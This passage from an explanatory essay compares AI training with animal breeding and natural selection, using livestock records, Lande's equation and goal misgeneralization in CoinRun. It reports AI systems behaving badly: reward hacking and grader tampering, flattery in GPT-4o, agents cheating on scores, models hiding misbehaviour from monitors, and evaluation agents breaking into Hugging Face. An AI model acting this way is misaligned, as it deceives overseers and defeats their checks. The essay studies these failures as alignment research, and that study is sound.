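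This comes closer than o3's promise-breaking to what Turner thought unlikely. It doesn't confirm the old assumption that reward must become the goal, because Qi and colleagues had picked environments in which exploiting the grader raised the score. Caring about the grader's verdict was a good way to score well there, and the model learned roughly that. Unlike humans, whose goals are not close to genetic fitness, the model seems to have learned to care about something quite close to the quantity it was trained on, and this made it worse.

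### What an explicit target allows

Even an incomplete objective is more useful to developers than none, because they can inspect it. In the flattery example, they could give the reward model a flattering and a candid answer, find the gap of 0.41, and work out the 98 percent before training the language model. When o3 beat the timing test, METR could compare o3's program with the scoring code and say exactly how it had done so.

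Developers can also hold the objective constant. If two versions of a model come from the same training run with the same rewards, a change in the rewards cannot explain why one of them breaks more promises. Biologists can seldom do this outside the laboratory. For example, as peppered moths became lighter again, the birds, the air and the competing moths were also changing.

Finally, developers can compare the objective with what they meant by it. METR made such a comparison with its two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could do so because its own staff had set the tasks and knew what would count as solving them. A biologist can find that a cuckoo chick gets food by exploiting its foster parents' instincts, and can measure how much this raises the cuckoo's fitness. But the biologist has no second, stricter count that treats meals obtained this way as failures, because no one set the cuckoo a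 task.

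## What happens when breeders select for a stated goal?

A farmer who breeds only from his best milkers uses the same mechanism as natural selection, but he decides beforehand what "best" means. Breeding therefore has a goal, which evolution lacks, and decades of farm records show how well breeders achieved it and what else changed.

### Predicting the response

For a single trait, breeders use a formula called the breeder's equation:

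response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. Suppose six-week-old chickens average 2,000 grams, and a breeder keeps parents that averaged 2,200 grams at that age, a selection differential of 200 grams. With a heritability of 0.4, which is typical for growth in poultry, the next generation should average 2,000 + 0.4 × 200 = 2,080 grams. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things like better feed, which chicks do not inherit.

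In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande extended the formula to several traits at once:

responses = genetic covariance matrix × selection gradient

The selection gradient measures how strongly selection favours an increase in each trait while the others stay the same. The matrix contains the genetic variance of each trait and the covariance between them, which is negative if genes that raise one trait tend to lower the other. If the variances are 4 and 1 and the covariance is −1.5, then

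change in trait 1 = 4 × gradient on trait 1 − 1.5 × gradient on trait 2

change in trait 2 = −1.5 × gradient on trait 1 + 1 × gradient on trait 2

If a breeder selects only for trait 1, with a gradient of 0.5, trait 1 rises by 2 and trait 2 falls by 0.75. Biologists call the change in the unselected trait a correlated response. To keep trait 2 where it was, the breeder has to also select for it with a gradient of 0.75, which reduces the gain in trait 1 by more than half, from 2 to 0.875.

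The same equation applies in the wild, where the environment sets the gradient. Breeders set the gradient by choosing the parents, but they have to work with the existing matrix, which they often don't know well. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) warn in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* that estimates of genetic correlations are seldom precise and can differ from one population to another.

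### Chickens that cannot stop eating

Poultry breeders succeeded in selecting for fast growth. According to Rauw and colleagues, meat chickens gained about 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 grams in 1996, and genetic selection accounted for 85 to 90 percent of the increase in body weight. Their review of more than 100 publications also lists the side effects.

| Problem | Birds selected for growth or weight | Comparison birds |
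|---|---|---|
| Chickens dead by 42 days of age | 9.7 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Chickens with abnormal growth of the shin bone | 47.5 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Defective eggs, such as eggs without shells | 17.1 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Turkeys killed in an outbreak of a bacterial disease | 11.8 percent | 1.6 percent |

The first two rows compare a 1991 commercial strain with an unselected population dating from 1957. The two had different ancestors, so selection may not explain the whole difference. The egg figures come from lines selected for high and low body weight.

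Selection for weight also changed what the birds were motivated to do. When experimenters damaged the part of the brain that controls appetite, hens from a low-weight line became obese but hens from a high-weight line did not, apparently because selection had already disabled their sense of being full. When researchers force-fed day-old chicks, low-weight chicks could take in 150 percent more than they ate by choice, while high-weight chicks could take in no more than they were already eating. One easy way to breed a heavy chicken is to breed one that eats until its gut is full. Roberts reports in *Side effects of selection in laboratory animals* that mice selected for growth also eat more, and that they often get fatter as they age because their appetite does not fall enough once they stop adding lean tissue.

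Natural selection would have limited some of the changes breeders produced. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the females and could no longer mate naturally. In the wild, they would have left no offspring, but farmers switched to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight.

Rauw and colleagues were looking for undesirable effects, so we can't infer from their review how common such effects are among all correlated responses. They expect that desirable effects exist too. Their evidence is weaker for cattle and pigs, which breeders had selected less intensely, for more traits and over fewer generations. In dairy cattle, for example, genetic studies link high milk yield to more udder infections but fewer ovarian cysts.

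### Milk and fertility

Dairy cows provide a cleaner test. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield per cow rose by 79 percent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. Over the same period, the time cows needed to conceive rose by about 30 days. The University of Minnesota had kept one group of Holsteins without selection since 1964, alongside a group it selected for milk. Fertility fell in the selected group, as it did nationally, and stayed the same in the unselected one. Because both groups lived under the same conditions, worse management is unlikely to explain the difference.

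Selection for milk could lower fertility in at least two ways. A cow that has just calved draws on her body reserves to make milk, and high-yielding cows draw on them more. In one study that Rauw and colleagues cite, cows giving over 12,000 kilograms lost 0.64 points on a five-point scale of fatness, while cows giving under 6,000 lost 0.38. A cow short of energy may take longer to ovulate again. Breeders probably made this worse by favouring angular cows, which, as *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* puts it, "*looked* like they produced more milk". Angular cows are thin, and thin cows tend to be less fertile.

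Selection for milk yield can also reduce fertility through hitchhiking. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to the calf together, so a variant that harms fertility can spread because a neighbouring variant raises milk yield. Ma and colleagues found 198 genes with known roles in fertility in or near the regions that selection had changed. This alone is weak evidence, because selection had affected about 40 percent of the genome, which was bound to include some fertility genes. Stronger evidence is that variants linked to more milk were more strongly associated with lower fertility in these regions than in the genome as a whole.

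American breeders had no genetic evaluation of fertility until 2003, and fertility improved once they began to select for it. Consentini, Wiltbank and Sartori (2021), in *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds*, credit two decades of such selection with "tremendous progress" in cows' genetic potential to reproduce. Some of this progress came from genomic selection, in which breeders rank animals by thousands of DNA markers. Genomic selection helps most with traits that are hard to improve by ordinary selection. Fertility is hard to improve this way because most fertility traits have a heritability below 5 percent, according to *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population*. Better management has also helped cows conceive, so genetics explains only part of the rise in pregnancies.

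*Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* reports that Norwegian breeders have included fertility in their breeding index, the weighted score they use to rank animals, since 1972. While fertility declined worldwide between 1985 and 2005, several measures of it stayed roughly constant in the Norwegian Red breed. This suggests that the decline was avoidable, although Norwegian Reds also differ from Holsteins in other ways.

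A trait still conflicts with the others after breeders add it to the index. The geneticist Douglas Falconer pointed out in 1960 that selection on an index should make the traits in it more negatively correlated. Variants that improve both milk and fertility spread first and soon become universal, so the remaining variation consists increasingly of variants that improve one at the expense of the other.

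Breeders also have to select for a measurement of fertility. The American one, daughter pregnancy rate, is calculated from how long a bull's daughters take to become pregnant. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* lists several ways a cow can do well on it. She may ovulate sooner after calving or need fewer inseminations. She may also show more obvious signs of being in heat, so that farm workers notice and inseminate her. On a farm that relies on such signs, this shortens the time to pregnancy even if each insemination is no more likely to succeed.

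### Kinder hens and tamer foxes

Breeders sometimes get an unwelcome result because their score leaves out the animals' effects on each other. If a breeder picks the hens that lay the most eggs in shared cages, some of them will be hens that peck their cagemates and take their food. From 1982, the geneticist William Muir housed families of hens together in cages, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family as a group.

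In the second generation, 68 percent of the hens died within a year. By the fourth, 8.8 percent did, and the average number of eggs per hen had risen from 91 to 237. Muir kept his unselected hens in single cages, so he could not exclude the possibility that conditions in the shared cages had improved. But mortality in the shared cages was now as low as among hens with no cagemates to peck them. Muir had changed what he scored, from the output of a hen to the output of a cage, and the total included the harm hens did to one another. (This is also a practical case of the group selection discussed earlier.)

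In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started a breeding experiment with silver foxes. He and his successors let only the tamest foxes breed, and within a few decades most of the foxes sought human company. Some also had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears. Many biologists interpreted these changes as correlated responses to selection for tameness, and thought they explained a "domestication syndrome" that dogs, pigs and other domestic animals supposedly share.

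Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in 2020, in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. Belyaev's foxes descended from farm-bred foxes on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding them since the late nineteenth century, and photographs from the 1920s already show friendly foxes and foxes with white patches. In figures that Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut published in 1999, about 12 percent of the tame foxes had a white star on the head, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary farm foxes, but floppy ears occurred in only about 0.2 percent of either group. The star may be a correlated response, or it may have become common by chance in a small breeding population. The increase in tameness, which Belyaev selected for, is not in serious doubt.

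### Dogs as a precedent for AI

Some critics of the argument from evolution think AI researchers should compare training with breeding. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano (2022) calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" because people can deliberately shape training. He imagines a programme that breeds humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. He thinks it would quite likely succeed, at least across the range of behaviour humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly fail only far beyond current human abilities. Christiano presents this conclusion as tentative, and it is not central to his own hopes for making AI safe.

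*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses dog breeding as an example. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. The essay claims that many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and that most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. It also argues that gradient descent should work better than breeding, because it does not have to wait for a useful mutation and because a language model can represent a complicated idea such as "what people want from a companion", which has no counterpart in a dog's genome.

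Dogs are an imperfect example of selection for a stated goal. Their domestication probably began unplanned, with wolves that tolerated people, and breeders have had written standards only in the last two centuries. Still, dogs are evidence that selection can sometimes produce animals that care about what their breeders want them to care about.

Defenders of the argument from evolution have two main replies. One is that dogs are friendly in familiar circumstances and remain less capable than their owners, so nobody knows what a dog would do if it could rearrange the world. The essay concedes this, and imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with owners who love them more and play with them better.

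The other reply is that breeders get traits they did not intend. Pugs and bulldogs have the flat faces their breeders wanted, but they also have trouble breathing. Defenders add that selection does not act on traits the selector can't perceive. Tigers are bright orange because the deer they hide from have trouble telling orange from green. Likewise, developers can't select against a property of a model that they can't see. Dog breeders at least started with a social mammal whose traits they knew fairly well.

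The livestock records support this second reply more than the first. Chickens grew and cows gave milk as intended, and the trouble came from traits that breeders had not scored. The records also give some support to Christiano, because breeders could get fertility and peaceful hens once they selected for them. We can't learn from the records or the dogs what happens when the animal is smarter than the breeder.

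Breeding is too reassuring a comparison for AI training in one respect, because a dog cannot work out that its breeder wants friendliness and act friendly in order to have puppies. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that at some level of capability, AI systems with a very wide range of motives would do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence. The honesty of the late version of o3 in the previous section depended on what the model believed its grader wanted, which suggests that models can already adjust to the person or program that judges them.

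### What carries over to neural networks

Side effects in animals have several causes, and only some of them can occur in a network.

| Cause of side effects in breeding | Counterpart in network training |
|---|---|
| One gene affects several traits (pleiotropy) | Yes, because one parameter affects many behaviours |
| Neighbouring genes pass to offspring together (linkage) | None in the network, but some in the data |
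| Traits compete for the same food and energy | Weak, since a network has a limited number of parameters |
| Breeding from few parents spreads harmful variants by chance | None in ordinary training |

The counterpart of pleiotropy is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's skill at coding is *u* + *v* and its honesty is *w* − *v*, where *u*, *v* and *w* are parameters. A training step that rewards only coding, with a step size of 0.1, raises *u* and *v* by 0.1 each. Coding improves by 0.2 and honesty falls by 0.1, although the reward did not mention honesty. For small steps, the general rule is

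change in behaviour 2 = step size × sum over parameters of (effect on behaviour 1 × effect on behaviour 2)

This sum corresponds to the covariance in Lande's equation. If honesty depended only on *w*, the sum would be zero and honesty would not change.

Linkage has no such counterpart, because nothing in gradient descent makes neighbouring parameters change together. But features can occur together in the training material. In the study of THINK-like answers described earlier, a style of answering seems to have spread because it often accompanied correct answers, much as a variant for low fertility can spread with its neighbour.

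The clearest example of a correlated response in language models is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples to have users ask for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. The context mattered, presumably because a person who secretly sabotages a customer's program is likely to be malicious in other ways, and the model had learned this association from human text.

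Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside models like this one that also occurs when a model processes the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. This is close to pleiotropy, with a shared internal feature in place of a shared gene. The sharing can also help developers, since training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the misalignment.

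AI developers can predict side effects more directly than breeders can. Breeders have to estimate the genetic covariance between traits from the records of many related animals, and the estimate may not hold for the next herd. Developers can calculate how a training step will affect a second behaviour if they have a score for that behaviour. But someone first has to suspect that the behaviour might change, for example that training a model to write bad code might change its answers about enslaving humanity.

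## Does it help that designers can revise the objective?

When American dairy cows became less fertile, breeders eventually added fertility to the traits they selected for. AI developers can revise a training objective too, and much faster. A critic of the argument from evolution can therefore admit that training sometimes produces the wrong behaviour, but reply that developers can try again.

Trying again involves five steps, and each has its own requirements:

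1. **Notice a fault.** Somebody has to know what the model should have done and see a case where it did something else.
2. **Find the cause.** Developers need records of the training and, ideally, versions of the model that differ in only one respect.
3. **Change the data or the reward.** They need examples or a score that favours the right behaviour, so they have to be able to recognize it.
4. **Retrain.** This takes computing time, and an earlier version to go back to if the change makes things worse.
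5. **Test again.** The test has to differ from whatever they trained the model on.

Natural selection removes some faults as well, because harmful variants leave fewer descendants. But nobody compares an animal with what it was supposed to be, and natural selection doesn't keep earlier versions. Light moths could return after the air became cleaner because the gene for light wings had survived. If it had died out, their return would have required a new mutation.

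### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

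In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

For example, suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs data makes up 20 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If that share rises to 40 percent and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.02.

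OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update itself revised the objective, so the ability to make revisions let OpenAI introduce this fault as well as undo it.

The tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

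Developers can sometimes revise the instructions instead of the reward. In inoculation prompting, a method from 2025, they tell the model during training that a trick is allowed. This is useful when they know about the trick but can't write a test that excludes it.

### Automated repairs

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied how much of this work AI agents can do themselves. It covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the research literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour, receive a score and try again. The agents were not allowed to use test data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

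On each of three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is low when a method does poorly on even one benchmark. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on three benchmarks and 5 percent on the fourth, the ordinary average is 61 percent, but the geometric mean is only 40 percent.

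For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the failure in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported that an agent could reduce sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

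Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each receive a score with a typical random error of 5 points, the best score will be about 13 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and conclude only that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

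People also decided which behaviours counted as failures and chose the benchmarks to measure them, which was the work that had gone wrong with GPT-4o. A blog post about the study has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's restriction to "well-characterized" failures matters because an agent can work on a failure in this way only if somebody has already noticed it and found a way to score it.

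The choice of score still mattered. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

### Selecting for passing tests

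Developers who revise a model until it passes their tests are selecting for passing the tests, which may or may not remove the flaw. Suppose that 30 percent of candidate models are flawed, and that the tests miss 20 percent of flawed models but never fail a sound one. Of every 100 candidates, all 70 sound models and 6 flawed ones pass, so 7.9 percent of the models that pass are flawed.

Now suppose they train against the tests and the number that pass rises to 94. The table shows two ways this could happen.

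| | Flawed, out of 100 | Pass the tests | Flawed share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the tests | 30 | 76 | 7.9 percent |
| Flawed models learn to pass, so tests miss 80 percent of them | 30 | 94 | 25.5 percent |
| Training repairs most of the flaws | 7.5 | 94 | 1.6 percent |

The second and third rows have the same pass rate, but the accepted models in the second are much worse than before. A new test could distinguish the two cases. If it detected 80 percent of the remaining flawed models, about 19 of the 94 accepted models would fail in the second row and about one would fail in the third.

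A fresh test loses this advantage once developers use it to choose between models. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further, so they did not count it as the final test of that method. They relied instead on the simulated conversations, which had played no part in the choice.

Some evidence suggests that training a model against a detector can teach it to evade the detector. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

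Models can also attack the test itself. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to solve separate cybersecurity tasks. An independent investigation found that much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brennan and colleagues caution that this does not establish how the agents acquired such behaviour, but it does show that testing can itself be dangerous.

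### Repairs that come too late

Within days, OpenAI was able to withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, because users had noticed the fault and the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

Yudkowsky raises a more serious objection in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, because a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals may leave nobody able to correct it. Such a system might also behave well until correction was no longer possible, so developers would not notice the fault in time. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a slower way to lose the chance to correct AI systems. People may come to depend on them so heavily that replacing them is impractical, just as nobody can now shut down the internet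 and design a more secure one from scratch.

Developers can reply that they will practise repairs on weaker models, and this has some support, because some repairs also worked on models 4.7 times larger. But those repairs were for familiar faults, and the largest models tested were far from the strongest available. The GPT-4o experience gives some confidence that a company can correct faults that appear quickly in a system it still controls, but it is weak evidence about systems that could resist being withdrawn.

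### Who selects the designers' objectives?

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update partly because users liked it, and a company that ignores what users like may lose them to a competitor. Developers choose the training objective, but competition influences which objectives are commercially viable and which companies stay in business.

Hendrycks argues that competition amounts to natural selection among AI systems. He uses a form of Lewontin's three conditions that does not require biology. AI systems differ from one another. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some systems spread more widely than others because companies copy or buy whatever works best.

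Hendrycks worries mainly about which traits will spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes earn more. If other companies copy the more profitable one, agents with weak constraints become common, even though nobody wanted this. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to deceive people and seek power, and calls them selfish.

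He calls a system "selfish" if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI system that puts a worker out of a job by doing the work more cheaply often meets this definition. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selection will favour selfish systems, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming, because many such systems would have no wish to harm or control anyone.

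Hendrycks anticipates the reply that people select AI systems deliberately, as breeders select dogs. He thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters little here, because developers under pressure mostly choose what keeps them competitive.

### Domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that the results of selection depend crucially on whether someone chooses the survivors. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders often kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. Biologists have good reasons to expect selfishness from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. They accuse Hendrycks of using the broad definition of natural selection to show that natural selection applies to AI, then relying on the narrower, blind kind to predict its results.

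They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how smoothly small changes in a trait affect fitness. Populations that score high on these dimensions are typical cases of natural selection, and others are marginal.

AI development looks like a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, which tangles the lines of descent, and they sometimes redesign a system completely instead of making small changes. Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is whether intelligent agents direct the process. They call today's AI systems domesticated because people control which ones get copied and released. A domesticated system in this sense can still be dangerous, since an army could domesticate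 one to kill. Systems would go feral if they began copying themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among feral systems would be very dangerous.

They also deny that competition must erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at the airline Pan Am, and the costly settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition between suppliers would lower standards.

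Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's conditions alone do not predict selfish machines, but their examples show why a human selector is not enough to prevent them. Competition rewards the safer product when customers can recognize a fault and the company loses money because of it, as happens when an airline's plane crashes. But early users of the flattering GPT-4o seemed to like it, so their reactions counted in its favour. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque, but they see no reason why this should favour selfishness.

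Boudry and Friederich's treatment of deception is less convincing. They say an AI system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness from its selectors, so deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. This is a fair objection to a purely Darwinian explanation. However, a system could learn to adjust to its grader because ordinary training rewarded doing so, as the late version of o3 seems to have done. They do not rule out such dangers but set them aside because they would not involve natural selection, even though any assessment of whether revision keeps AI safe has to consider them.

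### Two mathematical models

Two drafts from November 2026 examine when selection would favour well-behaved AI. In Brennan and colleagues' model, many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 percent. Copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce, and the rest disappear.

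An agent that always chooses the task is right most often, but if all the copies do so, they die out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Because growth multiplies across generations, as it did for the annual plants discussed earlier, the population grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of copies choose the task and 20 percent follow the rule. If each successful copy leaves two copies, this mixture grows by about 21 percent per generation on average, while an even split does not grow at all.

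Brennan and colleagues then consider socialization, in which an agent learns from experience how often people reward each choice. They find that later training can undo it. Suppose an agent makes each choice in proportion to the rewards it has counted, and has seen people reward conduct 90 times and the task 10 times. It chooses the task 10 percent of the time. After 20 rounds of training that reward only the task, it chooses the task 25 percent of the time, and after 80 rounds, half the time. With ten times as much earlier experience, it would take 800 rounds to reach half. A developer who revises a model to improve its skills may therefore reverse an earlier revision that improved its conduct, though more extensive earlier training slows the reversal. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas only on small neural networks, and do not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

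Lo and Zhao suggest that selection can favour AI systems that help people, even when helping slows the systems' own spread, if people rescue helpful systems after a failure. Copies of one model share parameters and computers, so a single breakdown can affect all of them.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a helpful copy leaves two copies in a normal period and a self-directed one leaves three. In one period out of ten, everything breaks down, and people restore only the helpful copies. A model whose copies are all self-directed dies out at the first breakdown. One whose copies are all helpful grows by a factor of about 1.87 per period. A model with 30 percent helpful copies does best, growing by a factor of about 2.17, so selection favours some helpfulness but far less than complete helpfulness.

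This advantage is fragile. Selection no longer favours any help if people mistakenly restore a quarter of the self-directed copies, or if those copies can restore themselves that often. In Lo and Zhao's fuller model, help also disappears when people's judgments are too inaccurate or when AI systems need people too little. Even where some help persists, it may not be enough for people to survive.

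Stricter control may not solve the problem. Lo and Zhao find that weak penalties leave self-directed behaviour advantageous, while very strong ones can make it more advantageous to evade control or merely appear helpful. Good behaviour that depends on restrictions may also weaken once the restrictions end.

Neither draft measures how real AI systems spread, but their models make the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics more precise. In Lo and Zhao's model, domestication works as long as people can tell which systems deserve to be restored and the systems still need people. But checking a system takes effort, and much of the benefit goes to people who did not do the checking. Selection can then favour people who leave the checking to others, until so few people check that the machines no longer benefit from behaving well.

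## Can a goal misgeneralize when nobody intended one?

A model that passes all its developers' tests can still go wrong in conditions the tests did not cover. It may become incompetent, but AI researchers worry more about goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They often give humans as an example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that people tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants, although evolution "optimizes for genetic fitness". The example may not fit the definition, because nobody intended people to have as many descendants as possible.

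### What the definitions require

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent that engineers have trained to maximize a reward *R* and then placed in a changed environment. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent now gets little reward because it still acts capably but appears to maximize a different reward, *R*′. They call *R* the intended objective and *R*′ the behavioural objective.

To make "acts capably" precise, they compare how well two hypotheses explain the agent's movements. One is that it is heading for some goal, and the other is that it is following a routine without a goal. The definition requires a low reward in the new environment and

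P(movements, if the agent has a goal) > P(movements, if it follows a routine)

In a test on a small grid, the formula gave a 99.99 percent probability that an agent had a goal when it went to the place where its target had been during training. When an agent got stuck after its starting position changed, the probability was about 7 percent.

The definition by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, covers any learning system and has three conditions:

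- In the new situation, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal, in the sense that a little extra tuning would get it to do so.
- Its actual behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

The model doesn't have to want this other goal or represent it internally.

Inner misalignment, the mismatch between formula and learned goal introduced in the first section, does not depend on anyone's intentions. Hubinger and colleagues compare the learned goal with the "base objective", whatever criterion the training process uses to choose between possible systems.

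Goal misgeneralization, taken literally, does not apply to evolution, because nobody intended anything. Both definitions of it use the word "intended", but their formulas refer to the training score. This mismatch causes no trouble in AI research as long as the score is correct, and Shah and colleagues study models that go wrong despite a correct score. But a score is correct if it captures what the designers wanted, and evolution had no designers.

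We could define goal misgeneralization without referring to anyone's intention, as a mismatch between the training criterion and the system's behaviour. Shah and colleagues understand inner misalignment in the same way. This definition applies to evolution only if evolution has a base objective.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest inclusive fitness "in some environment" as a first approximation of natural selection's objective. If they mean the environment our ancestors lived in, the criterion does not apply to a couple who use contraception today. If they mean wherever people happen to live, the couple scores low, but selection is still acting on people there, so the couple's case is part of training rather than a later test.

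Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose training never ends. It is rewarded for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At any moment, everything that has happened so far counts as its training. At first the agent is so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increases its reward. Once it is skilled, it cuts down all the trees in most copies of its world and gets almost no reward for a long time, until it learns to leave some standing. We could treat human history in the same way, with everything before contraception as the training. But the agent's case differs from natural selection because someone decided beforehand what it would be rewarded for.

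### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, since no agent ever earned anything for reaching the end without the coin.

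To test whether the agents were heading for the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept running right. But the part of the program that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates.

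When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also made the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests it had only been running into coins by accident.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that results improved greatly when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the right goal by continuing to learn on levels with moved coins, without any reward information from them. But engineers have to know what to vary. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that some usual remedies can backfire. For example, a better model of the world helps an agent make fewer mistakes, but if the agent has the wrong goal, it will also pursue that goal more competently.

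### Harder cases in language models

It is often less clear whether a language model's goal has misgeneralized. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that it had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred this answer, in which case the model was doing what the training rewarded. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

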